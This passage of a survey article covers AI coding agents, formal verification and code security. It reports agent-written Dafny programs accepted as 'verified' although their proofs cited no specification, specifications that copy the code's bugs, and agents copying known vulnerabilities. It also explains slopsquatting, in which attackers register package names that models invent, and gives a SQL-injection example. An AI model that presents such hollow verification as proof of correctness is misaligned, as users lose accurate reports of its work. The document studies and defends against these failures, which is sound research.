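The post's author then spent a weekend trying to break the library with a Claude agent and several fuzzing and memory-checking tools. After more than 105 million runs, the agent found no memory errors in the verified code. But it did find a buffer overflow in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that every Lean program needs to run. The bug was in a function that reserves memory for arrays, and it affected every version of Lean up to then.

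Both findings favour proof in a way, because the verified part withstood heavy attack and the fault was in a part that nobody had verified. The distinction may not matter to a user, since an attacker who can overflow the runtime's memory doesn't need a bug in the compression code. A proof about the compiled program, like those in Anthropic's study, would have had to cover the runtime too.

### Has verification gone mainstream?

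In December 2025 Kleppmann predicted that AI would bring formal verification into mainstream software engineering. Kleppmann argued that models would make proofs vastly cheaper, and that the large volume of AI-written code would increase demand for them, because a proof would let developers be sure the code worked without reviewing it. Kleppmann expected the limiting factor to be culture, not technology.

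Kleppmann's prediction about cost has come true quickly. He thought it easy to imagine fully automatic proof writing "in the next few years", and for competition problems it took ten months. Interest has grown too. *The Case Against Formal Verification, 50 Years Later* (Gavran, 2026) cites a spike in Google searches for formal verification. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) describes how Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, used a couple of short prompts to have Claude Opus 5.5 formalise part of Anthropic's software, which led to 16 pull requests fixing bugs. Keles, who had made much the same prediction as Kleppmann, wrote in November 2026 that AI had made verification mainstream and that it was hard to argue otherwise.

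Keles' evidence is a boom in startups, a few very large projects and a lot of talk among people who build coding tools, none of which shows that ordinary teams prove things about their code. Pi's *agent-formal-verify*, an add-on that teaches coding agents to use verification tools, had about 2,500 downloads a month in late November, which is low for a mainstream tool, though it is only one package. Hansen (2026), in *To save software engineering from LLMs, we need a mainstream verifiable language*, argued in June that verification tools had had no noticeable effect on the wider culture of software engineering. Hansen thinks better models won't change this by themselves, because engineers must at least know that provably correct code is possible before they will ask an agent for it.

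Kleppmann was right about the cost, and apparently also right that habits would change more slowly. At the end of 2026, proving code correct is more mainstream as a topic of discussion than as a practice.

### Large programs

Real codebases are much bigger than competition problems, and the work of proving them correct is mostly unfinished. In *Formalizing CPython*, Andrews and Zhang (2026) had Claude Opus 5.5 translate the functions of CPython, the program that runs most Python code, into Lean and prove properties of the translations. The project's 613,318 lines of Lean cover only 16% of CPython and 10% of its core, but the work has already produced 418 bug reports. About 55 of these are for bugs that let ordinary Python code crash the interpreter or corrupt its memory.

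Runtime Verification, the company where Tolmach and Klaus work, reports a similar partial result for a Linux driver with a known security hole. In the driver, one pass through the data counted too few items, so a second pass wrote past the end of the space reserved for them. The company proved that the count is never too low in its version, but it has not finished proving the full theorem. Loops were among the hard parts. It had proved that no division takes place in 5 of the 11 loops, the ones whose structure makes it clear that they end.

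Langley notes that even when a proof exists, it can be complicated enough to make the checker use vast amounts of memory.

### Systems that are hard to model

Before an agent can prove anything about a program, the prover needs a mathematical description of it. For a single function running on one thread, software can usually translate the code into such a description mechanically. Serbanuta and colleagues translated the code for nearly all of their problems this way, then ran the translated programs on 19,555 test cases. Every output matched the original program's.

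Programs that do several things at once are harder to prove correct. Tolmach and Klaus use the example of a queue that several threads share. Before anyone can write a proof, somebody has to decide whether it should show that items come out in order, that no thread can block the others forever, or that memory stays intact. They also have to decide which operations happen in one indivisible step, and what happens if the computer runs out of memory.

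Proofs about distributed systems, which run on many machines that exchange messages, often need a simplified model of the system that a person or an agent writes by hand. Language models can write one that looks right but describes something else. When researchers asked Claude for a model of Etcd, a database that uses a protocol called Raft to keep its copies on different servers in agreement, it returned essentially the textbook description of Raft. That description passed every check but had little to do with Etcd's code. Tolmach and Klaus report that across leading language models, such descriptions scored near 100% for syntax but about 46% for agreement with the real system. A proof about the wrong model may still lead someone to a bug, but it guarantees nothing about the program. Tolmach and Klaus's company sells expert help with this problem, though the Etcd example comes from an outside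 benchmark.

User interfaces pose a different problem because nobody can write a formula for what makes one correct. Keles compares a program to a car, with the database as the engine and the interface as the seat. Engineers can state exactly what an engine must do, but a good seat depends on taste and on who sits in it. An agent could prove that the total on a checkout page equals the sum of the prices, and customers might still be unable to find the button.

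### Upkeep when the code changes

A proof applies to one version of a program. If a later change makes the digit-reversing loop handle two digits at a time, the old invariant may no longer hold after each pass, and the proof would then fail even if the new code is correct. Proofs about other functions that rely on the loop can fail too. The seL4 team used the term "proof engineering" for arranging proofs so that they need less repair after each change. Langley thinks this may matter much less now that a model can write a new proof.

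For small functions, a rough estimate supports this. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the average active developer produced about 44 pull requests a month. If each one changed three functions with proofs, and each new proof cost $1.20, the total would be about $160 per developer per month. Functions in a commercial product may take much longer to prove than competition problems, though, and the estimate does not extend to a proof of 600,000 lines. If a pull request changes what the program is supposed to do, the specification has to change too, and somebody has to read the new specification before a proof that the code meets it is useful.

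## What if the specification is wrong?

A verifier checks code against a specification, so a proof is only as useful as the specification. If one agent writes the code, the specification and the proof, all three can be consistent while the code still fails to do what the user wanted. For example, a `largest` function that always returns 0 can pass Dafny if its postcondition requires only a result of at least 0.

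### Three things "verified" can mean

Vempaty and colleagues argue that a single success rate for verification hides three separate questions:

1. Does the verifier accept the program?
2. Does the proof refer to the specification?
3. Does the specification capture what the user wanted?

The second question arises because some systems keep the specification and the code in separate files. For the largest-number task, the specification might define a predicate, which is a named true-or-false condition:

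```
predicate MaxCorrect(nums: seq<int>, result: int) {
  result in nums && forall n :: n in nums ==> n <= result
}

method Largest(nums: seq<int>) returns (result: int)
  requires |nums| > 0
{
  result := 0;
}
```

The predicate is right, but Dafny accepts the useless method below it because the method has no postcondition and so never uses the predicate. Adding `ensures MaxCorrect(nums, result)` would make Dafny reject the method. If the predicate required only `result >= 0`, Dafny would accept the method even with that line, and the failure would come under the third question.

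Vempaty and colleagues answer the second question with a short program that looks for a postcondition naming something from the specification file. The program takes under ten milliseconds, but it wrongly rejects good postconditions that name nothing from the file, such as `ensures r == 2 * x`, and wrongly accepts references to predicates that are always true.

### Accepted proofs without a postcondition

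They ran this check on programs that Claude Opus 4.7 wrote with a method another team published in 2025. The last two rows are shares of the programs that Dafny accepted.

| | HumanEval | LeetCodeDataset | LiveCodeBench v6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dafny accepts the program | 99.1% | 97.2% | 92.2% |
| It has any postcondition | 5.3% | 9.6% | about 11% |
| A postcondition refers to the specification file | 1.9% | 2.7% | 2.3% |

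For about 19 in 20 of the accepted HumanEval programs, then, Dafny had proved nothing about whether the answer was right. It had still proved that the programs stop and never do things like read past the end of a list.

The prompt may explain most of the gap. Its worked example was a method with no postcondition, followed by test cases that Dafny assumes during the proof and checks only when the program runs, and the model copied that pattern. Vempaty and colleagues warn that their experiment can't separate the prompt from other causes, and they blame the way people report verification, not the 2025 method. The programs were mostly correct, with 92.6% passing the HumanEval tests, but the 99.1% figure gave almost no guarantee of that.

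Their own system is stricter and rejects any component whose proof doesn't refer to the specification. It still produced fully verified Rust programs that failed hidden tests, with 124 of 1,080 (11.5%) failing on MBPP-Rust and 229 of 1,545 (14.8%) on the LeetCode problems in *VeriContest*. A weak specification is the obvious explanation, but errors in the translation from Dafny to Rust, the test software or the tests themselves could also have caused the failures, and the study doesn't break them down by cause.

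The other 1,316 verified LeetCode programs passed their hidden tests, but only 535 of them (41%) also passed a direct check of their specifications against the benchmark's. More than half of these programs therefore seem to have been verified against a specification that differs slightly from the task.

### How specifications go wrong

People usually picture a bad specification as one that leaves something out. *VerusEval* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a function that should return the shortest list in a collection. The model's postcondition required the right length but did not require that the list come from the collection. Given [1, 2] and [3], the function could return [9].

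A precondition can also be too strict. Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues (2026), in *Verus-SpecGym*, describe a task of finding the first position of a number in a sorted list. One faulty specification requires every element to be strictly larger than the one before. A proof under that precondition doesn't cover lists with repeated numbers, which are the only lists where the requirement to find the first position matters.

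In the extreme case, no input satisfies the precondition. Every program then meets the specification, because no permitted input could make it fail. Logicians call a proof that a program meets such a specification vacuous. Tolmach and Klaus cite an example from mathematics, in which researchers gave a translation model the deliberately false step "if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51" (the correct value is 9 × 5 = 45). The model translated this into Lean with x as a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, so the false statement became provable.

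Cases this blatant are rare in code. Of 7,081 Verus specifications with an accepted proof in *VerusEval*, only 104 had an impossible precondition or a postcondition that is always true. Subtler faults were much more common, although most of the models in that study are now old.

An agent that reads the code first may copy the code's bug into the specification. In *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave three models 903 wrong solutions to programming-contest problems, together with the problem statements, without saying that the solutions were wrong. A faithful specification should make such a program fail verification. Only about a quarter of the programs received a specification that was well-formed and, by an automated classification, matched the problem.

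With GPT-5.5, 33 of the wrong programs passed verification. In 6 cases the specification was too weak, and in the other 27 it described what the code did instead of what the problem required. In the same way, the version of `largest` that starts its running maximum at 0 would pass with a postcondition that the result is the larger of 0 and the biggest element.

A pass was still informative, because GPT-5.5's specifications accepted 25% of the correct programs in the study and under 4% of the wrong ones. The study ran the models with reasoning switched off, so today's agents may do better.

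One precaution is to have the model work out the conditions from the problem statement before it looks at the code. This alone barely helped. The three models together succeeded 680 times, compared with 676 with a plain prompt. Adding rounds of repair, with a language model judging when to stop, raised the total to 799 of 2,709.

### Running the postcondition as a test

Software can often turn a postcondition into an ordinary program and run it. *VeriContest* presents a tool called Post2Exe that does this for Verus. The tool checks whether the postcondition accepts correct input-output pairs and rejects wrong ones. For the largest-number task, the postcondition "at least 0" accepts the wrong answer 0 for [5, 3, 7], which exposes the fault.

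The wrong outputs come mainly from running deliberately damaged versions of a correct program. Each problem has an average of about 2,250 wrong outputs and 246 correct pairs. Post2Exe converted 85% of the benchmark's postconditions, and people had to review the rest, such as those that make claims about infinitely many values.

The tool found 60 incomplete postconditions among roughly a thousand, after people had reviewed the specifications. One belonged to a function that returns the first and last positions of a number in a sorted list, or −1 for each if the number is absent. The postcondition accepted the answer [-9, -8]. Such a gap is easy to miss because readers don't expect a position to be −9.

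This is still testing, so it can miss errors for the same reasons. Wang, Jiang and colleagues deliberately weakened 415 postconditions, and a similar set of tests caught 334 of them, or 80%. Of the specifications that passed every available test in the main experiment, Verus could prove only 63% equivalent to the benchmark's own. Some of the rest may be equivalent too, since a failed proof doesn't establish a difference.

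The benchmark's specifications also had flaws. *VerusEval* flagged 61 of 762 as suspicious, and reviewers judged 36 of those probably defective. After one was repaired, 10 of the 11 specifications that had disagreed with it matched it.

Agarwal and colleagues got harder tests from Codeforces, a contest site where competitors write inputs to break each other's solutions. The best model they tested, Gemini 3.1 Pro, wrote specifications that passed all the tests on 77.8% of 581 tasks, and other leading models of early 2026 did so on 51% to 58%. A language model acting as judge missed 26% of the faults found by running the specifications.

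Running a specification is therefore worthwhile wherever it's possible. But the tests need known correct answers, and most new features don't come with them as contest problems do. An agent adding a discount rule to a shop's software would have to get a few worked examples from the owner, and those would cover far fewer cases than a contest's test suite.

### Translating the specification back into English

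Somebody who can't read formal logic could ask a model whether a specification matches the request, but a model that has just read "sort a list" is biased toward reading the specification as one for sorting. To avoid this, *claimcheck* (Amster, Baker and colleagues, 2026) has one model translate the specification into English without seeing the request, and another compare the translation with the request.

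In one of their examples, the request is to remove the first element of an array. The postcondition is:

```
ensures a[0..a.Length - 1] == c[..]
```

It looks plausible, but the first model translates it as everything except the last element, and the second model then spots the mismatch immediately.

They tested the method on 362 Dafny specifications, 182 of them faulty. Dafny accepted every faulty specification, along with code that satisfied it. The score was the average of the share of faithful specifications that the method confirmed and the share of faulty ones that it disputed. A single model that was given both texts scored 84.0%, or 88.9% when its prompt included a list of harmless rewrites and common mismatches. The two-step method scored 93.1%.

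The benefit may not last. In a variant where the judge also saw the formal specification, the gain shrank as the judge got stronger, and with the strongest judge the two-step method scored within a point of the single model with the list. The English translation could still be useful because a user can read it, but the user then has to trust the translator.

### A formal language close to the user's words

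Another approach is to make the specification itself readable. *Towards Formal Verification of LLM-Generated Code from Natural Language Prompts* (Councilman, Fu and colleagues, 2025) describes Astrogator, a system for verifying programs in Ansible, a language for configuring servers. The specification is a query in restricted English with an exact meaning, such as "if file foo not exists then create file foo". The user confirms the query. A verifier then works out what a generated program would do to a server in any starting state and compares the effects with the query. A hand-built knowledge base supplies technical details, such as the Debian package name for the Python library numpy, `python3-numpy`.

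Six models, all old now, wrote 1,260 programs for 21 tasks. Astrogator accepted 277 of the 334 correct programs (83%) and rejected 856 of the 926 incorrect ones (92%). It rejected some correct programs because they used `/bin/zsh`, while the knowledge base listed only `/usr/bin/zsh` as the location of zsh.

Even so, one in five of the programs the verifier accepted was wrong, because the models had produced so many wrong ones. If a newer model got 90% of its programs right and the verifier's two rates stayed the same, about 99% of the accepted programs would be correct. But those rates might well change, since a better model's remaining mistakes would probably be harder to detect.

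Most of the wrongly accepted programs were written for one task, which was to copy a file from one place to another on a remote server. The programs copied it from the controlling computer instead. Astrogator accepted them on the assumption that the files on the two machines had the same contents, and it reported this assumption so that the user could object. Three other programs were supposed to restart a server if necessary but restarted it every time. The verifier accepted these programs because the query didn't forbid extra actions.

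Councilman and colleagues wrote the queries by hand, so they didn't test whether ordinary users can spot a wrong query. They also doubt that the approach would work for a language like Python, which people use for so many purposes that a readable query language would either leave out too much or fill up with technical detail.

*FlowCheck* (2026) makes a similar compromise for web applications built with AI. Its constraints cover only things a user can see, such as actions, page elements and where information goes. An ordinary program checks them, so the result doesn't depend on a model's judgement. This approach would suit a rule about which page of an online shop shows a customer's address, but hardly one about how the shop calculates tax.

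### Written policies as logic

Companies often already have written requirements in their policies. *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, by An, Bayless and colleagues, describes Automated Reasoning checks (ARc), a service Amazon sells. ARc checks a chatbot's answers about a policy, not code, but it has to solve the same problem of turning ordinary language into logic.

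A language model first translates the policy into logical rules, which an expert can review. When the chatbot answers a question, three models separately translate the answer into the same logic. A solver compares the translations, and the service approves the answer only if all three agree and the answer follows from the rules.

ARc reached 99.4% "soundness", which An and colleagues measure as the share of all decisions that were not wrong approvals. Under the standard definition, a sound checker never accepts anything wrong. ARc made 10 wrong approvals in 1,689 decisions, but a service that approved nothing would score 100% on this measure. ARc approved only 179 answers, so about one approval in 18 was wrong, and it approved only 14.9% of the valid answers. With one translation instead of three, it approved 28.0% of the valid answers but made 27 wrong approvals.

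This is a reasonable tradeoff for an airline that would rather transfer a customer to a person than promise a refund it doesn't owe, but a coding agent would get very little done if its checker rejected 85% of its good work.

Those results used rules that no person had reviewed. In a small case study on an airline's refund policy, several hours of expert work raised the share of valid answers approved from 25% to 45.5% and cut wrong approvals from two to none. The service exposed an error typical of written rules. The policy first ruled out refunds for anyone who didn't travel on a flight that operated, then listed exceptions, such as passengers the airline had refused to let board. The translation made both rules absolute, so they contradicted each other on whether those passengers were entitled to a refund.

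An agent could cross-check specifications for code in the same way, by having several models each write a specification from the same request. Disagreement would often reveal that the request was ambiguous. Agreement would be weaker evidence that the specifications are right, because different models tend to make the same mistakes. Comparing specifications can also be hard. *How Powerful are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (2026) reports very low success rates for models proving two non-trivial specifications equivalent.

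### Sixteen bug fixes and no proof of correctness

Formalising code can help find bugs even when nobody has reviewed the specification, as in Boris Cherny's 16 bug fixes. Claude rewrote code from the Claude Agent SDK, Anthropic's toolkit for building agents, in Lean and sometimes in TLA+, a language for describing systems whose parts run at the same time. The bugs included race conditions, faults that appear only when events happen in a certain order.

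Some people who replied to Cherny's post concluded that verification now took only a prompt, while others said that nobody knew what such proofs verified. Tolmach and Klaus think the sceptics are partly right. The bugs were real and the method is an excellent way to find them, but it doesn't show whether the code is correct.

The Lean version is Claude's interpretation of the code, and it could easily leave out what happens after an error. As with the textbook description of Raft, a bug in the Lean version is worth looking for in the original, but a proof about the Lean version doesn't guarantee anything about the original.

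Tolmach and Klaus give another example from ZooKeeper, software that coordinates groups of servers. A model-written description used a set to store the votes that a server receives, so outdated votes remained. The real code replaces a server's old vote with its new one.

They prefer to translate the code with an ordinary program that follows fixed rules, because fixing a faulty rule corrects every later translation. An easier check is to run the original and the formal version on the same random inputs and compare the results. This can't prove the two are equivalent, but it would probably have exposed a mistake like the one with the votes.

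### What else a proof takes on trust

Some proofs contain deliberate gaps. Verus has two commands, `assume` and `admit`, that are much like Lean's `sorry`, and a programmer can also mark a function so that Verus accepts it without checking its code. *VeriContest* ran Verus with a setting that forbids all three.

Translating a specification from one tool to another can also change its meaning. Before proving the *VeriContest* programs correct in Lean, Serbanuta and colleagues had to restate 1,007 Verus specifications in their own notation. An ordinary program translated 768 and Claude translated 239. The benchmark's tests could check 658 of the translations. The team reviewed a sample of 40 to assess another 178, and examined the remaining 171 individually. The team found no errors, but the proofs for the unsampled specifications rely partly on the sample being typical.

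The model of the machine can also be wrong. Java's binary search broke when the sum of two positions became too large. Dafny's type `int` has no upper limit, so a proof about the same algorithm written with that type would succeed and be valid. The bug would appear only when the algorithm ran with Java's 32-bit numbers. Serbanuta and colleagues' translation keeps Rust's limits and treats a sum that is too large as a failure, so the proof has to show that this can't happen.

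The program is compiled after it is proved, so the proof does not cover errors the compiler introduces. In Vempaty and colleagues' experiment, 209 of the LiveCodeBench programs that Dafny had accepted could not be compiled into Python. Such failures are annoying but safe because they are visible. A compiler that silently changed what a program does would be much worse, and only a proved compiler or a proof about the compiled code rules that out.

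The checker is probably the smallest concern. Proof checkers do have bugs, but thousands of people rely on the same small kernel and have a reason to look for them. But a specification for one company's refund rules may have only one reader. In *VerusEval*, tests revealed faults in 23.6% of the specifications whose proofs Verus had accepted, and no known checker fails nearly that often.

### The case for partial specifications

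Defenders of verification can reply that a specification can be useful without being complete. "The program never crashes" means the same thing for almost every program, so experts can define it once, with little room to misunderstand the user. Anthropic's proofs for 123 libraries used such a property, and the work exposed hundreds of bugs that years of random testing had missed.

Partial specifications can catch logic errors too. For `largest`, requiring only that the result be in the list is enough to reject the version that starts at 0. This condition would accept a function that always returns the first element, but an agent is much less likely to write that by accident. *Intent Formalization* (2026) reports that postconditions written by language models caught one in eight of the real bugs in Defects4J, a collection from large Java projects. That is a modest share, but it didn't require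 full specifications, and those models were much weaker than today's.

*Intent Formalization* also recommends class invariants, conditions that must hold for a piece of data before and after every operation on it. One good invariant can replace hundreds of specifications for individual functions. In a shop's accounts, the invariant might be that each customer's balance equals the sum of that customer's transactions. The owner can understand this rule, and it applies to every payment, refund and correction, including those made by features an agent adds later.

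The reply is convincing as long as people name the property that was proved. "Proved never to crash" is a true and useful description of a `largest` function that returns 0 for [-3, -1], but "verified" would mislead almost anyone who used the function. Vempaty and colleagues therefore want anyone who reports how often a verifier accepts programs to also report whether the proofs refer to a specification, whether the specifications reject wrong answers, or both.

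A partial specification does less for someone who mainly wants fewer bugs. Most agent mistakes are logic errors, and a program can apply the wrong discount to every order without crashing. The most useful properties to add are probably those that would be expensive to violate and that the user can check by reading a sentence, such as "a refund never exceeds the original payment."

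## Do symbolic checks make agent-written code more secure?

People who use a program as intended may never notice a security flaw. *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge et al., 2026) describes a run in which the model Kimi-K3 rebuilt the part of a Java application that imports data from uploaded archives. The specification required parsing each entry as YAML, a text format for data, and did not mention attackers. The model wrote 207 lines, tested them with its own 33 checks and fixed a bug with corrupt archives. The code passed all 14 hidden functional tests but failed all four security tests. The model had used the YAML library's default settings, which let the uploaded text determine what kinds of Java object the program creates, and attackers can often use that to take over a server. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol used the library's safe mode and passed all the tests.

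"Mostly correct" code is also less reassuring when an attacker is looking for the failures. A program that fails on one input in 10,000 will serve most people well because they are unlikely to enter that input, but an attacker who finds it once can use it repeatedly.

### How often agents write insecure code

Veracode's *2026 GenAI Code Security Report* tested models on 80 coding tasks that can be solved securely or insecurely. The average security pass rate was 56%, compared with 55% in Veracode's first report, and the best model, GPT-5.5, reached 68%. Pass rates were high for database injection (83%) and weak cryptography (87%), but low for cross-site scripting (15%), which lets an attacker's script run in other people's browsers, and log injection (12%), which lets an attacker forge log entries.

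Veracode sells scanners and recommends its own products in its press release *LLMs Are Getting Smarter but Not Safer* (2026), so it has an interest in a bleak result. The release also gives averages of 51% for coding models and 52% for general-purpose models, which can't combine to the overall average of 56%, so the figures presumably cover different sets of models.

Academic studies often attack the running program instead. Wu, Ge and colleagues took 150 real vulnerabilities, removed the code around each one (a function, a file or a larger part of the project), and had agents rewrite it from a description that never mentioned security. Lunghi and colleagues used 84 Python tasks from BaxBench, a benchmark of web-server applications. *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (De Moura, Matuschek and colleagues, 2026) used CWEval, a set of 119 short functions. *Secure and Functional Code Generation with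 Self-Evaluation* (2026) tested Claude Code on 48 tasks. The results below are for one recent model from each study.

| Study | Model | Code that works | Code that works and is secure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu, Ge and colleagues | GPT-5.6 Sol | 89.1% | 24.7% |
| Lunghi and colleagues (BaxBench) | DeepSeek-V4.1-flash | 65.9% | 38.9% |
| De Moura and colleagues (CWEval) | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94% | 66% |
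| *Secure and Functional Code Generation with Self-Evaluation* | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 94.2% | 86.7% |

Rates from 25% to 87% can't all describe agent-written code in general, and much of the difference probably comes from the tasks. Wu, Ge and colleagues favoured vulnerabilities in large projects that took a lot of code to fix, and every task came from a place where the original developers had written a vulnerability. The best score, 25.1% for Claude Fable 5, therefore shows that agents often repeat human mistakes, but not that they write less secure code than people. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) reports a best result of 23.8% on SecureVibeBench, a similar benchmark of 105 C and C++ tasks.

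The easiest remedy is to ask for secure code. When Wu, Ge and colleagues added one sentence asking for code free of plausible vulnerabilities, GPT-5.6 Sol's share of programs that both worked and were secure rose from 24.7% to 46.2%, but DeepSeek-V4-Pro's rose by only about one percentage point. On the 48 tasks, a similar request made Claude Code's programs more secure, but they worked less often, so the share that met both conditions rose only from 86.7% to 87.9%.

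### Better models have narrowed the gap

De Moura and colleagues generated 380,800 programs using three generations of models from each of seven families. In every family, the newest generation wrote more programs that both worked and were secure than the first did. But the newest models still had a gap between working code and secure code, ranging from 13 percentage points for GPT-5.6 Sol to 28 for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

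This is compatible with Veracode's flat average, because an average over all models can hold steady while the best ones improve if weaker models keep joining the test. The size of the gap can also be misleading. Google's gap barely changed at one attempt per task, because its shares of working programs and secure programs both rose by about 25 points.

Some newer models have also reintroduced old weaknesses. In one kind of task, earlier models wrote code that did a plain text search, while the newest flagships from Google, OpenAI and DeepSeek wrote code that treated the user's search text as a pattern with special symbols. An attacker can write a pattern that keeps the server busy almost indefinitely. Upgrading the model can therefore make one part of a program less secure, even if the new model is better overall.

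A library can sometimes help more than a better model. In CWEval's tasks on checking a token's signature, a secure solution accepts only a named signing algorithm. Of the working Go programs, 73% were insecure, compared with 4% of the working Python programs. The Python library requires the programmer to name the algorithm before it decodes a token, so nearly every program did. That required argument is a small symbolic guardrail that works regardless of the model's security knowledge.

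Existing code also affects whether agents write secure code. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 20 tasks in real C and C++ projects. Each task had two versions, which differed only in whether similar code elsewhere in the project was secure. GPT-5.6 Sol avoided the vulnerability in 91% of attempts when the similar code was secure and in 42% when it was not. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra were affected too, and the average drop across five models was 35 percentage points. When asked to review their vulnerable code, the agents identified the flaw in about 70% of cases, so they had evidently copied many flaws that they were able to recognize.

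### Following a customer's name into a database query

Data-flow analysis, or taint tracking, looks for places where untrusted input can reach a dangerous operation. This function finds a customer's orders:

```
def find_orders(request):
    name = request.args["name"]
    query = "SELECT * FROM orders WHERE customer = '" + name + "'"
    return db.execute(query)
```

The function works for the name `Ada`. With the name `' OR '1'='1`, the condition becomes `customer = '' OR '1'='1'`, which is true for every row, so the function returns every customer's orders. This is called SQL injection, after the language of the query.

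The analyser needs a list of sources, where untrusted data enters, and a list of sinks, where it can do harm. It then works through the function:

1. `request.args` is a source, so `name` is untrusted.
2. `query` contains `name`, so `query` is untrusted.
3. The text passed to `db.execute` is a sink, and `query` reaches it. The analyser reports the whole path.

If a variable is untrusted on one branch and trusted on another, the analyser treats it as untrusted after the branches meet. For a loop, it repeats the analysis until no variable's status changes. This simple version always stops because there are finitely many variables and each can change from trusted to untrusted only once.

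The standard repair keeps the name out of the query's text:

```
db.execute("SELECT * FROM orders WHERE customer = ?", (name,))
```

The database now treats the name only as a value, and no untrusted text reaches the sink. CodeQL, GitHub's analyser, supports such searches on a large scale. According to *Security of LLM-generated Code* (2026), CodeQL turns a program into a database that includes its data-flow graphs, and security rules are queries on that database. Bandit and Semgrep, the tools that Lunghi and colleagues used, mostly match suspicious patterns in the code. Pattern matching is faster but gives less information about where a value came from.

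The analysis can raise false alarms. Suppose the original function first checked that the name was one of three fixed names. The query would then be safe, but an analyser that didn't recognise the check would still report it. The analysis can also miss a real vulnerability if a source of untrusted input was left off its list.

The repaired function still lets anyone who types a customer's name see that customer's orders. This analysis can't detect the problem because no untrusted text reaches the query, so no data-flow rule is broken, and the code doesn't specify who may see which orders. Agents also handle this kind of problem poorly. Wu, Ge and colleagues found that the six models wrote working and secure code in 34% of attempts at memory-safety tasks, where the defence is usually a local check, but in under 1% of attempts where the program had to withhold information. Someone has to state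 an access rule before a model can be expected to follow it or an analyser to check it.

### Missed flaws and false alarms

The main weakness of scanners is that they miss many vulnerabilities. In Lunghi and colleagues' experiment on SecEvalPlus, a benchmark of 140 Python tasks, between 62% and 87% of the working programs failed a security test, depending on the model. Semgrep and Bandit together flagged at most 5.6% of these insecure programs, so an agent that fixed every flagged program would still have left at least 94% of them insecure.

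On tasks chosen because they trigger alerts, the tools caught 80% to 94% of the insecure programs. But they also flagged most of the secure ones, and 39% to 52% of the working programs they flagged were judged safe. For DeepSeek-V4.1-flash on BaxBench, alerts did not help identify vulnerable applications. Attacks succeeded against 38.6% of the flagged applications and 41.0% of all working ones.

Two studies differ on how reliably CodeQL, a static analyzer, judges the security of generated code. In *Persistent Human Feedback, LLMs, and Static Analyzers for Secure Code Generation* (2026), people judged 61% of a set of generated programs secure. CodeQL agreed with them on 61% of the programs and Semgrep, another analyzer, on 65%. A tool that called every program secure would also have agreed with them on 61%. *Understanding and Improving Model Editing for Secure Code Generation* (2026) checked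 40 of CodeQL's verdicts by hand and disagreed with only three. It used CodeQL to look for specific weaknesses, which may suit the tool better than a general search.

Better rules can reduce false alarms, but they can also miss real vulnerabilities. *An Empirical Analysis of CodeQL False Positives and Query Refinements* (2026) reports refinements for Java that removed over 80% of the false alarms the researchers had reviewed. Across the full set of alerts, the refinements removed only 16% of the false alarms, and they also removed one in eight of the known real vulnerabilities from the reports.

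### Security and function after feedback

Returning alerts to the agent does make its code more secure, but it often breaks the program. The figures below are from Lunghi and colleagues' 73 Python tasks that tend to trigger alerts. With their Steering method, which interrupts the model as soon as a line triggers an alert, the results before and after were:

| Model | Judged secure | Working | Both |
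|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-flash | 54.3% → 77.6% | 96.3% → 82.2% | 52.5% → 64.4% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 42.0% → 56.6% | 82.6% → 62.6% | 34.7% → 30.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 14B | 47.9% → 57.5% | 72.6% → 57.5% | 31.5% → 28.8% |

All three models wrote more secure programs, but only the strongest produced more programs worth using. The two Qwen models are old, so the first row is the better guide to current agents. A language model decided which programs were secure, which is partly a matter of judgement. When two experienced engineers labelled 50 of the programs, they agreed on only 33.

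DeepSeek's share of good programs would have risen from 10% to 57% if the analysers had been used to judge them. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of this research, warns that studies that judge programs only with a static analyser overestimate security by a factor of 7 to 21, and that 37% to 60% of the programs rated secure don't work.

Attack tests can mislead in a similar way. On BaxBench, Steering cut the share of applications that the researchers could exploit from 32% to 22%, but part of that drop occurred because Steering had made many applications unreachable from outside.

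### Package names that attackers can register

Most programs use packages, ready-made code that a tool downloads from a public registry such as PyPI for Python or npm for JavaScript. Models sometimes name a package that doesn't exist. In an attack called slopsquatting, an attacker can prompt the same models to collect such names, then publish a malicious package under one of them. The next developer or agent that follows the model's suggestion will install it.

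Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, asked each of five models from late 2025 and early 2026 about 40,000 programming questions. Between 3.6% and 5.0% of the packages they mentioned did not exist, roughly the level of the best commercial models of 2024. 104 of the invented names came from all five models, so an attacker who registered one of them could reach users of several companies' models. The models had no tools, and an agent that looks packages up may do better.

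Attackers do not seem to have exploited this much so far. About 1% of the invented names had an owner six months later, and some of those owners may be researchers or defenders. At least one of the registered packages contained malware. The models also suggested at least 23 names that had hosted malware until the registries removed it.

The simplest check looks up each package name in the registry before the agent installs anything. *Names Can Hurt (2026)* describes a system that extracts the names from a model's answer, checks them and asks the model again if one looks invented. After several failures, it passes the job to a different model. *PackMonitor* runs a similar check earlier, while the model is still writing the name.

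Looking up a package name mostly helps before an attack. If the name doesn't exist, the installation would fail anyway, but the lookup also keeps the name from staying in the code until somebody registers it. Once an attacker has registered the name, the lookup succeeds and the harness installs the malware. An approved list prevents this because the harness installs only packages that somebody has already accepted, but it also blocks every good package that nobody has reviewed.

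Even this check may block correct code if it treats import names as package names. For example, a Python program that contains `import yaml` uses a package called PyYAML. Churilov's earlier list of names shared by all five models included 26 that came from correct import statements.

### The case for hard rules during generation

Livshits (2026), in *LLMs + Security = Trouble*, argues that using AI to check AI-written code is "fighting fire with fire". The most important vulnerabilities often require a long chain of unusual conditions to trigger, and no checker can explore every path through a large program. If an AI attacker finds no vulnerabilities, that is weak evidence that none exist. A real attacker may have a better model, more computing power or more time.

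Livshits finds formal verification attractive in principle but poorly suited to people who accept whatever the agent writes. Unless the process is fully automatic, somebody has to confirm specifications and decide what to do about failures. Livshits therefore wants hard rules applied during generation, such as checking the bounds of every array access and sanitizing all text that goes into a web page.

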